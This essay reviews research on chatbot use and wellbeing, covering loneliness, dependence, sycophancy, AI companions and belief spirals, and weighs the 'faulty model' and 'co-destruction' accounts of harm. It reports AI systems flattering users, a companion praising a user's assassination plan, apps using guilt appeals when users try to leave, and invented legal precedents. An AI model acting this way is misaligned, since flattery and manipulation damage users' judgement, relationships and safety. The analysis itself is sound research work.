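*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation. Conversations were personal (for example, about what the person was most grateful for), impersonal (for example, about how historical events shaped modern technology) or on any topic the person liked.

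The study measured four outcomes: loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Emotional dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

Among people who spent the same amount of time chatting, those who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. Personal conversations led to more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less dependence. All of these differences were small. The largest difference in emotional dependence, between the engaging voice and text, was 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

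At the end of the month, people who chose to chat for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on the assistant, showed more problematic use, and socialised less.

Only the comparisons between assigned conditions can be read as effects of the chatbot. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a later difference is probably due to the condition. But the researchers did not assign some people to chat for longer than others, so another event could cause both longer use and loneliness. Suppose a participant's partner leaves in the second week. He starts talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a day, avoids his friends, and is lonelier by the end of the month. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that would not account for a breakup that happened later.

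Even the comparisons between conditions are less reliable than they look, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent, which the conditions themselves affected. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who spends six minutes a day is therefore unusually keen if they use text but about average if they use the engaging voice, so comparing the two partly undoes the randomisation. If longer use does cause dependence, the adjustment also hides any harm the engaging voice did by keeping people talking.

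On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and socialised slightly less. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could be due to something else, such as the time of year.

### Did the effects depend on the user?

A joint harm requires an interaction effect, and Fang and colleagues tested for several. For example, among people who chatted for a long time each day, those using the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than those using text. Since participants chose how long to chat, this shows only that people who used the neutral voice heavily fared worse, not that the voice is worse for heavy users.

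Comparing the assigned conditions among people who already differed is more informative. Among participants who were most dependent early on, those with the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those with text, so the warmer version seems to have been better for the people most at risk. Impersonal conversations led to more problematic use among people who already had a problem. But the researchers first measured dependence after a week of chatting, and they made many comparisons of this kind, so I wouldn't put much weight on any single one.

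The paper also describes "interactions" with personal traits. People who attached easily to others became lonelier, and people who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent. These analyses treat each trait as a separate predictor, so they don't show whether the trait mattered more with one version of the chatbot than another.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 sites. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

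Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by a small margin of 0.10 standard deviations. If the groups had started equally lonely, a random person from the two-week group would end up less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the break had no effect. The difference was still there two weeks after people could use AI again. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Their working time did not change significantly, and their general well-being did not improve significantly.

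Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an assistant. One example was asking family members for recipes. Looking up a recipe with an assistant is not emotional dependence, but asking a relative for one tends to lead to conversation about other subjects. If people lose these conversations by asking an assistant instead, it can displace relationships without being sycophantic or pretending to be a friend.

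The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the other group. The researchers got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for this difference. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude anyone too attached to consider it. Of those in the two-week group who stayed to the end, 81% managed the full fourteen days. Most of them could therefore stop when paid to, which suggests that their reliance was not very hard to reduce.

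Zhao and colleagues found that a break from ChatGPT had a larger effect on people who had been using it for longer, but that people who spent more time on it each day benefited no more than others. If long hours with a chatbot made people lonely, we would expect the heaviest daily users to gain most from a break. This gives some reason to doubt that usage time caused the loneliness associated with it in the MIT and OpenAI trial, though Zhao's participants estimated their own daily use. The result for longer-term users concerns how a person's history interacts with having any assistant at all, so it doesn't show whether a different assistant would have suited them better.

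### Wanting it more and liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this pattern in a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

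The researchers varied how much the model acted like a potential friend, by joking, expressing feelings and claiming to have had experiences. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in one direction. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by multiplying the vector by different numbers from −1 to +1. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters or British politics, and varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

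At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew faster over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Four weeks with the relationship-seeking versions made no measurable difference to emotional or social health.

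People became most attached at a warmth setting of about +0.5, and the warmest version put some of them off. The researchers estimate that typical models released in 2025 were at about +0.3, close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that over the month they wanted the AI more while liking it less. This is a pattern in people's ratings, not a diagnosis. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and for every 23 who had personal instead of political conversations. Among people who had both the relationship-seeking version and personal conversations, about one more in every 11 showed it, presumably compared with people who had neither.

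We can't tell from this whether there is an interaction between a warm assistant and a user who confides in it. The effects seem to add up, since one in 23 plus one in 23 is about one in 11, but they would do so even if there were a large interaction. In the invented figures below, the percentages are shares of people who show the pattern.

| | Avoiding, political | Seeking, political | Avoiding, personal | Seeking, personal |
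|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 20% | 24% | 24% | 28% |
| Nothing but interaction | 20% | 20% | 20% | 28% |

In both rows, relationship-seeking AI and personal topics each raise the rate by 4 points on average, and together they raise it by 8. But in the second row, relationship-seeking AI raises the rate only when people discuss personal topics. We can't tell from the averages which row is closer to the truth, because each average already contains half of the interaction. We would need the rates for all four groups. Most of the interactions the paper reports are between the treatment and time, such as attachment growing faster with a warmer model.

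### Talking to an assistant about a quarrel

An assistant could also displace relationships by making people worse at repairing them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people read about a dispute from an online forum and imagined themselves as the person forum members had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds.

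The table shows the difference a sycophantic reply made on seven-point scales. "Repair" includes apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

| Task | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
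| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the assistant more and were about 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. That willingness is the evidence for the "dependence" in the paper's title, but wanting to return to an adviser after one pleasant conversation seems much weaker than being unable to do without it.

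A bigger problem is the lack of a neutral assistant for comparison. In the live chat, the researchers told the other assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so we can't tell how much of the difference came from one assistant's flattery and how much from the other's criticism. If Nadia had talked to the critical version about her manager, she might have been more willing to apologise for things she hadn't done.

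The researchers tested whether many factors changed how sycophancy affected people's judgement of the dispute. The tone of the reply and whether people thought a human had written it made no significant difference. Neither did most personal traits, which led the researchers to conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. The two exceptions were that sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective and that, in the first experiment, people who liked AI became surer that they were right. The finding about objectivity is hard to interpret because people can only judge an adviser's objectivity after reading its advice, and a flattering reply may itself seem objective.

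### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) shares two researchers with the earlier study but includes the neutral assistant that study lacked. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. People with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. Many of the topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement might do real harm.

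After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also came closer to preferring the assistant over friends and family for personal advice, but they did not spend less time with other people.

The researchers think the assistant raises people's standards for feeling understood. Users never have to explain the background to an assistant twice, and it isn't tired after work. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand the same problem would take more effort. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough. The disagreement may not have been Nadia's only reason for dropping her friend. By then, talking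 to the assistant was much easier than having lunch with a sceptical colleague.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether sycophancy turns people against whoever they are complaining about. In their study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than those who talked to a neutral one. This isn't a direct replication of the earlier experiments, which measured whether people thought they themselves were right. But it makes me suspect that some of the difference in those experiments came from the critical assistant.

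The three-week trial also tested for interactions, meaning whether the effects differed between kinds of people. They were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This is some evidence against the idea that sycophancy harms only a susceptible minority, but the trial could easily have missed such a difference. In an experiment split evenly into four groups, the estimate of an interaction is twice as uncertain as that of an average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people. Suppose sycophancy had an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on half of the participants and 0.1 on the other half. With about 340 people in each condition, a trial would miss this difference roughly three times out of four. In those cases, the researchers would see an average effect of 0.2, similar to the ones they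 reported, and no significant interaction.

### Do habits spread to other people?

The harms to relationships discussed so far come from people asking less of each other or expecting more. People might also pick up bad manners. They don't have to say please to an assistant or make up with it after being rude, and habits formed this way may carry over into how they treat each other. Gu, Chen and colleagues call this "norm leakage" in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*.

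The most direct evidence cited comes from Tey and colleagues, who had 1,261 people work with GPT-4. They told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. People who thought they were dealing with an AI were more demanding, and afterwards they judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. In another experiment, 4,171 people played economic games, and those who had met uncooperative bots cooperated less with humans afterwards.

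These effects are short-term, and neither experiment varied sycophancy. Tey and colleagues changed only what people believed about their partner, so their result would apply to a blunt assistant as much as to a flattering one. Gu and colleagues hypothesize that sycophancy makes leakage worse, and they note that researchers have hardly begun to test which users are most affected.

### Companions on Character.AI

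Most of these trials recruited ordinary people to use general-purpose assistants. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters, such as a boyfriend, a mentor or someone from a cartoon. Of those adults, 237 donated a total of 4,664 chats.

Only 12% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Among people who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. A survey that only asks people whether they have an AI companion will therefore miss many who do.

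People who gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots had lower well-being than other users. The gap was wider among those who used them more intensively and those who disclosed more about themselves. The researchers tested these interaction effects properly, but both factors describe how a person uses the chatbot, so the study doesn't show that some kinds of user do badly with some kinds of character. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who are already miserable have more to disclose.

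People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and they also had lower well-being. The 2025 paper found no evidence that companionship is especially bad for isolated people. The association between companionship and well-being was not significantly different for people with small networks, so these look like two separate effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) combines them when it reports that users with limited social networks who seek emotional support from companions have lower well-being, which makes companionship sound especially bad for isolated people.

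*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a follow-up that questioned Character.AI users twice, reports that users who kept up AI companionship had lower well-being partly because they had less contact with people. Companionship can lower well-being in this way without any interaction effect.

### Users who choose the personality

Users also shape the companion. On Character.AI, people can browse characters made by others or write their own, specifying a name, a personality and guidelines for the character's behavior. Someone who wants a boyfriend who never argues can ask for one. Some people then work to preserve the personality they chose. One person in the Stanford chat logs kept pasting a saved personality into new conversations.

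Many people choose a sycophantic assistant even after trying others. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants without labels, then pick one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 55% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

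These choices could increase harm even if no assistant got any worse. In the invented table from the first section, susceptible users suffered 10 harms per 10,000 with a candid assistant and 100 with a sycophantic one. The average is 55 if half of them use each assistant, and 82 if 80% choose the sycophantic one. Nobody has shown that susceptible people choose sycophancy more often than others do, but it is plausible because people with small social networks use assistants for companionship more often.

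The trials mostly prevent users from gradually turning the assistant into what they want, which is half of the feedback loop between user and assistant. Kirk and colleagues used steering vectors partly because participants can't easily override them with instructions, and Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after each conversation. Both decisions make it easier to isolate the assistant's effect on the user.

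An assistant may partly shape a user's choice to use it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking model raised people's interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100. Companies can also make it harder to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals. These tactics kept people in the general population talking longer, so they look more like a product fault than a joint harm.

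### Relief from loneliness

There is also good evidence that chatbots can help. In a randomised trial that Gu and colleagues cite, symptoms of depression fell more after two weeks in people who used Woebot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, than in people who received only information. Woebot is designed for therapy, so the result may not carry over to a general assistant or a chatbot playing a boyfriend. But Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models also improved people's mood straight after a conversation, though the benefit shrank over the month.

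AI companions may be less habit-forming than people fear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A habit is not the same as dependence, though, and people return to many activities without coming to harm.

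Among the Character.AI users, heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being, and companionship was the only use associated with lower well-being. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes research in which users of a social chatbot came to trust it, confided in it more and felt that it knew them. According to the review, companionship research relies more on observation than AI therapy research does, so it is harder to say what caused any improvement.

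An AI companion can both help and harm the same person. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which companions improved users' mental health but may have weakened their relationships with other people. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (HIIT, 2026) describes a similar mix of effects in a study that combined social media data with users' own reports. A study that measured only mood, or only time spent with friends, would have missed one of these effects.

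It is still unclear whether lonely people gain or lose most from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. The paper's title, however, suggests that loneliness increases the risk of dependence. Both could be true, since someone with nobody else to talk to has the most to gain from a companion and would also find it hardest to give up. To find out, researchers could randomly assign lonely and less lonely people to warmer or cooler companions, follow them for several months, and then ask them to stop using the companions.

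## Is co-destruction a better description than a faulty model?

A lawyer asks an assistant for precedents. The assistant invents one, and the lawyer puts it in a court filing. An employee named Nadia becomes sure that her manager is trying to push her out. A retired man starts asking an assistant things he used to ask his daughter, such as how to prune a rose or reset the boiler, and after a year he and his daughter rarely speak.

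Calling the assistant faulty explains the lawyer's case well, Nadia's partly, and the retired man's hardly at all, since every answer he got may have been correct. Value co-destruction describes all three, because in each case an interaction left somebody worse off. But it predicts much less, and it may not explain any of them.

### What each side brings

Service researchers would begin by listing each side's resources. The user brings attention, trust, judgement and what they tell the assistant about themselves. The assistant brings knowledge, fluency, availability and agreement.

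| User brings | Assistant brings | A combination that helps | Misintegration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Fluency | A reader follows a clear and correct explanation | The lawyer takes a well-written citation for a real one |
| Disclosure | Agreement | Someone who is grieving feels understood | Nadia's suspicions come back to her as findings |
| Judgement | Knowledge | A patient goes to the doctor with better questions | A user asks for verdicts and stops forming their own |
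| Attention | Availability | A student practises Spanish at midnight | Late-night chats replace sleep and friends |

The same two resources can help one person and harm another, so harm can occur without anyone contributing anything bad. This also means we can't predict from the resources alone which will happen. We call a combination misintegration once we find that it left someone worse off, so saying that misintegration caused the harm adds little to saying that there was harm.

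We can be more specific about agreement. If an assistant would agree with anything, its agreement only looks like a resource, and Nadia is combining it with real trust. The harm should then grow with the gap between how selective she thinks the assistant's agreement is and how selective it really is. But this prediction comes from the theory of evidence, not from the concept of misintegration.

### When the misuse is welcome

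Plé and Chumpitaz Cáceres described misuse as using resources in a way that is inappropriate or that the other party did not expect. Sycophancy often doesn't meet the second criterion, because many users expect it and like it. According to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, users objected when OpenAI released a less sycophantic ChatGPT-5 in August 2025, and the company said it would make the model "warmer and friendlier". When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between unlabelled assistants, more than half picked the sycophantic one.

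We could use the word "inappropriate", but then we have to say by whose standard. It can't be Nadia's, since she approved of every reply. Service-dominant logic makes this harder, because it holds that the person who uses a service determines its value from their own experience. Taken literally, this means the month was good for Nadia unless she later changes her mind.

The concept therefore needs a standard of well-being other than satisfaction. One candidate is what Nadia would think if she knew all the facts. This respects her values, but the assistant may have influenced those values, and she may never learn the facts. Another is a set of outside measures, such as whether her belief is true and whether she still sees her friends. These are easier to check, but somebody else has to choose them, and people sometimes have good reasons to stop seeing a friend.

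*LCAM* (Reani and Tian, 2026), a framework for finding out how conversations with AI systems go wrong, also includes the norms of the assistant's role. For example, an investor may want a definite answer, but a financial assistant should still make the uncertainty clear. This works best where a profession has already settled its norms. It is less clear which norms apply when someone consults a general assistant about a quarrel at work, where its role is partly that of a friend and partly that of a counsellor.

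None of these standards is enough on its own. A reasonable compromise is to worry when satisfaction rises while the outside measures get worse, as happened to Nadia.

### Was any value destroyed?

Alexander and Vallström want service researchers to drop the term "co-destruction". A belief spiral is a good test of their reasons because it is about as close to a jointly produced harm as we can find.

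Alexander and Vallström argue that the term "co-destruction" rests on a misreading of co-creation. Vargo and Lusch meant that value always arises through several parties' contributions, whether or not the result is good. Plé and Chumpitaz Cáceres, however, cite advice that companies should sometimes avoid co-creating value with a customer, which makes sense only if co-creation is optional. If co-creation already includes bad outcomes, there is no need for an opposite term.

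"Co-destruction" accurately describes Nadia's month. She and the assistant produced the timeline and the letter together, in the same way that a user and an assistant produce a good letter. But the label doesn't explain why this collaboration went badly when most do not.

Their objection that nobody can destroy value that never existed applies only partly to a belief spiral. Nadia had a friendship and a tolerable relationship with her manager, and she lost some of both. But the conversations created the false belief. Alexander and Vallström likewise argue that interactions create anger and disappointment. They also object that "destruction" suggests permanent loss. Some people do recover from belief spirals, including the man in Østergaard's case report.

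Finally, they object to the "co" in "co-destruction" because they find that in most published examples, one party did the damage or merely disliked the experience. One study treats queuing as co-destruction for people who mind it, even though others in the same queue don't. Another counts a strike by ambulance drivers as co-destruction, though the drivers were presumably creating value for each other.

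This objection fits the lawyer's invented precedent well but fits a belief spiral poorly. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, delusional messages from either side helped predict delusional messages from the other. However, the objection does expose an ambiguity in "co-destruction", which could mean that both sides help cause a loss or that both suffer one. Nadia and her assistant both contributed to what happened, but the company behind the assistant kept a satisfied customer.

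Alexander and Vallström would say instead that interactions create value, which can be positive or negative. This is clearer and works better for mixed cases. The retired man saves time and keeps his roses alive, but he also loses touch with his daughter. We can record the gains and the loss without deciding whether value was created or destroyed overall.

They also think that older theories already cover what co-destruction researchers study. Employees who misuse resources by accident cause service failure, and those who do it on purpose commit service sabotage. Customers who do it on purpose are misbehaving, and those who do it by accident may not have learned their role. The invented precedent is a plain service failure. Nadia's month doesn't fit any of these categories, because the assistant did what she asked in a way she liked, and she used it much as its makers intended. "Negative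 value" is a better term than "co-destruction", but the older theories don't make the idea of joint harm redundant.

Some service-dominant theorists now go further and reject the idea that two parties each bring their own resources. On their relational view, intelligence is the capacity of a whole system of people, software, data and rules to adapt through feedback, which can amplify or limit a change. It doesn't belong to any one person or machine, and each participant's abilities take shape through their relations with the others.

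This corrects a weakness in the table of resources. Nadia came up with four of her five incidents only after the assistant asked for more. Her trust in the third week also came partly from the sympathetic replies in the first two. Her friend was the main source of feedback that could have kept the belief in check.

But it is hard to explain what went wrong using the relational view. Nadia and her assistant adapted to each other smoothly, and as a system they were doing well, since she kept coming back and it kept helping. To say that she was harmed, we have to consider her separately from the system again, as we also do for the swap test.

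### Alignment as something that happens in conversation

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Most of it focuses on the model. Several groups of researchers now argue that alignment also depends on how a conversation develops, so developers can't fully ensure it in advance.

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue that people's values depend on the situation, and that misalignment emerges when a reply clashes with something the user cares about. They asked 12 researchers who use language models in their work to keep a diary of replies that didn't quite fit. In four workshops, the participants discussed what had been at stake and designed ways to respond. The participants had experienced misalignment less as abstract ethical violations than as unexpected answers, failed tasks and social missteps. Some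 saw deliberately not using the model as a way to deal with misalignment.

This approach assumes that users know something the developers don't, which is often true. But it depends on users noticing that something is wrong. Nadia thought every reply fitted, so she would have had nothing to write in her diary.

Reani and Tian don't rely on the user to notice. They define alignment in a conversation as a fit between what the system does, what the user is trying to achieve, what the task demands and the norms of the setting. They look for failures at five levels:

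- perceptual: can the user notice what matters?
- semantic: do both sides mean the same thing?
- affective: is the emotional tone appropriate?
- cognitive: can the user reason with the answer?
- ethical: are the system's authority and limits clear?

At each level, the system can do too little, which they call underfit, or too much, which they call overreach.

Reani and Tian's worked example is a published dialogue in which a simulated client says that her father may have wished she had never been born. The chatbot reflected this belief back in validating language, and her view of herself got worse. They mainly diagnose cognitive overreach, because the chatbot supported her instead of helping her examine the thought. It also treated her interpretation as fact, sounded warmer than was safe, and acted like a therapist without a therapist's accountability.

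Nadia's assistant made similar mistakes. Separating them is useful because they call for different changes. An assistant could remain just as warm while making clear that nobody had established why her manager left her out. But Reani and Tian present the framework as conceptual, and nobody has shown that different people would apply it to the same conversation in the same way. Hindsight also makes it easier to say that an assistant overreached.

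Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, offer a more precise formulation, which came out of a workshop with 70 researchers from machine learning and the social sciences. Standard training chooses the assistant's policy $\pi$, its rule for selecting replies, so that each reply gets a high score. They propose choosing it so that the whole course of the interaction does:

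$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\left(x_t,\ a_t^{H},\ a_t^{AI};\ \tau_{<t}\right)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t^{H}$ and $a_t^{AI}$ are the actions of the human and the AI system, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. The score $r$ depends on both sides' actions and on their history. Chen and colleagues point out that an action people prefer in the moment may lead to a worse outcome later, for example by making them rely too much on the system.

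An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a conversation has ten replies. An agreeing reply scores 8 and a candid one scores 5, but each agreeing reply lowers the score of every later reply by 1, because the user gets out of the habit of checking. An assistant that picks the best-scoring reply each time will always agree, for a total of 8 + 7 + 6 and so on down to −1, or 35. An assistant that is always candid gets 50.

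An assistant gets the highest possible total, 56, by being candid for seven replies and agreeing in the last three, when too little of the conversation is left for the damage to count. So it matters a great deal where the scoring stops, and most of Nadia's losses happened outside the conversation. Scoring whole conversations still requires a standard of well-being, because somebody has to define $r$.

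*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) challenges a more basic assumption, that users know what they want. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water, and it floods the room while he sleeps. They argue that people often turn to an assistant while their goals are still vague and would normally work them out along the way, but the assistant treats the request as complete and fills in the rest.

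Jo and colleagues identify causes among both users and developers. Users prefer quick results, misjudge what the assistant can do and struggle to put their needs into words. For example, someone who asks for productivity tips may really be burnt out. Developers train models to follow instructions as though the user's intentions were already settled, and a single text box encourages one-shot requests. Jo and colleagues describe three resulting failures, in which the assistant acts before the user has formed an intention, satisfies the user at the expense of longer-term goals, or anchors the user's later thinking on the first suggestion.

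All three happened to Nadia. On Monday she wanted to know whether it was strange that she had been left out, and she had no plan to accuse anyone. A timeline is a way to set out evidence, so once she had one, it was natural to think about what it proved. This is a difficulty for the faulty-model description, because we usually call a reply faulty when it misses what the user wanted or needed, and part of what Nadia wanted took shape in response to the replies.

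Having the model ask more questions doesn't necessarily help. When Jo and colleagues tried two existing methods for making models more collaborative, one often produced finished work too early, and the other tended to ask generic and sometimes unnecessary questions. They also count sycophancy as evidence that the model is biased towards immediate compliance, so their argument adds to the faulty-model description more than it replaces it.

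### Thinking with an assistant

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that some delusions belong to the person and the chatbot together. The paper builds on theories of distributed cognition, which hold that thinking can extend beyond the brain into tools and other people. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of a museum in his notebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that we should count the notebook as part of Otto's memory because it does the job of memory for him.

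Osler then imagines an Otto who uses a chatbot instead. If the chatbot adds a made-up "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" to his list of favourite places, Otto may search Manhattan for a museum he seems to remember. The chatbot's error has then become part of how he remembers.

In other cases, the error comes from the user. Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021 to kill the Queen. He had told his Replika companion, "Sarai", that he was an assassin. It replied that it was impressed, and later called his plan wise. Osler notes that he might once have planned the attack in a journal. A journal would have recorded his delusion without expressing approval. The chatbot was a tool for thinking that also seemed like someone who shared his view of the world.

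Osler treats distribution as a matter of degree, increasing with how much people trust a tool, how easily they can reach it and how closely it adapts to them. This suggests that a false reply will do more damage to someone who relies on the tool for more of their remembering or planning, because they have less left to check it against. It may also mean that a distributed belief weakens when the person loses access to the chatbot and its records, whereas a belief that the chatbot only caused would persist. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a test would be hard because people who lose access to a chatbot often also start talking to their families again, which could itself weaken the belief.

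*Rethinking AI Psychosis*, a later paper by Nielsen and Osler (2026), shifts attention away from particular beliefs. They suggest that long use of a sycophantic assistant can cause "existential drift", a gradual change in what someone experiences as real and ordinary. People normally rely on others to correct and add to their perspective. A chatbot has no perspective of its own, but users may feel that it is playing this role. Someone could therefore drift away from the shared world without holding any belief we could identify as false. Researchers who check conversations for false statements would miss this drift, though it is hard to say how they should measure it instead.

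### Fragile glass

The strongest defence of the faulty-model description is that sycophancy could be what philosophers call a disposition, a property that a thing has even when nothing triggers it. A window is fragile even if nothing ever hits it. Its fragility shows only when something like a cricket ball does, but the ball doesn't share the fragility. Sycophancy would likewise show only when a user has a mistaken belief, but the model would have had it before that user arrived and would still have it with the next one.

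This also answers the argument from interaction effects. A window survives a balloon, and a brick wall survives a cricket ball, but a cricket ball breaks the window. That is a large interaction effect, and the fragility still belongs to the window. Similarly, when susceptible users suffer far more harm with a sycophantic assistant than with a candid one, we can't conclude that the sycophancy is shared. We would expect the same result if the assistant has a fault that some users trigger more than others.

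There is good evidence that developers can change sycophancy without changing the users. OpenAI dealt with the flattering GPT-4o update by restoring the old model. In the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the choice of chatbot mattered far more than its interaction with the user's vulnerability. Nielsen and Osler attribute sycophancy to how developers design and train chatbots, not to accident. Although Chen and colleagues want to optimise the whole interaction, their method adjusts only the AI system's policy.

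A defender of the model-centred view can answer the objection that sycophancy is less stable than fragility. Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile of the user made several models more agreeable, and Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's earlier messages strongly affected its later ones. The defender can accept both findings because the weights set in training don't change during a conversation. A tendency to become more agreeable as the conversation goes on is therefore also a disposition of the model.

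This defence works, but it makes the description less useful. If we can define dispositions as narrowly as we like, they can include "a tendency to side with hurt employees against their friends in the third week". We could discover that tendency only by studying conversations with hurt employees, which is what the interactional researchers recommend.

Sycophancy is distinct from the harms it can contribute to, such as a lost friendship, a false belief or a psychotic episode. Whether these harms occur also depends on the person, so knowing that a model is sycophantic doesn't tell us which users will be harmed. The most sensible conclusion is that sycophancy is a fault in the assistant but some of the resulting harms are joint, so both descriptions can be right.

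### The vulnerable user

The opposite view is that the assistant matters little because these users were already unwell or likely to become so. Nielsen and Osler give several reasons to take this view seriously for psychosis. If chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, we might expect to see many more cases, given how many people use them. People with existing problems may also seek out more intense conversations. Even when psychiatrists recognise an outside cause, such as drugs, predisposition seems to play a part too. The term "AI-induced psychosis" may therefore be a little like "job loss psychosis", in that it names an outside event but leaves out the person's predisposition.

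History also gives some support. Nielsen and Osler mention an 1810 description of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an air loom was influencing him. Delusions take their content from the surrounding culture, so patients who would once have talked about looms may now talk about chatbots. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports a similar finding by Morrin and colleagues, who identified three common themes in recent cases: revelations about reality, a sentient or divine AI, and romantic attachment. Morrin says that these match long-standing types of delusion, but that the chatbots' responsiveness has shaped and reinforced them.

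Low rates of psychosis among chatbot users don't rule out that assistants contribute to it. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is vulnerable, and that a sycophantic assistant causes one in 20 of these people to have an episode they would otherwise have avoided. Such episodes would affect only one user in 20,000. Low rates are evidence against the idea that chatbots often cause psychosis in people regardless of whether they are vulnerable, but they are what we should expect if an episode requires both a vulnerable person and a sycophantic assistant.

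The vulnerability account also explains little about milder harms. Batista and Griffiths did not select their participants for vulnerability, yet confirming examples still made those participants more confident. Nielsen and Osler don't use the account to excuse the technology. They describe companion chatbots as products of deliberate choices about tone, memory and personality, which may affect people's mental health.

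### What each description predicts

The descriptions differ most clearly in what they lead us to expect.

| Description | Invented precedent | Belief spiral | Growing dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | A better model invents fewer, whoever asks | A candid model helps nearly everyone | Little, if the answers are good |
| Vulnerable user | Little | The same people develop similar beliefs with any assistant | Lonely people come to depend on whatever is available |
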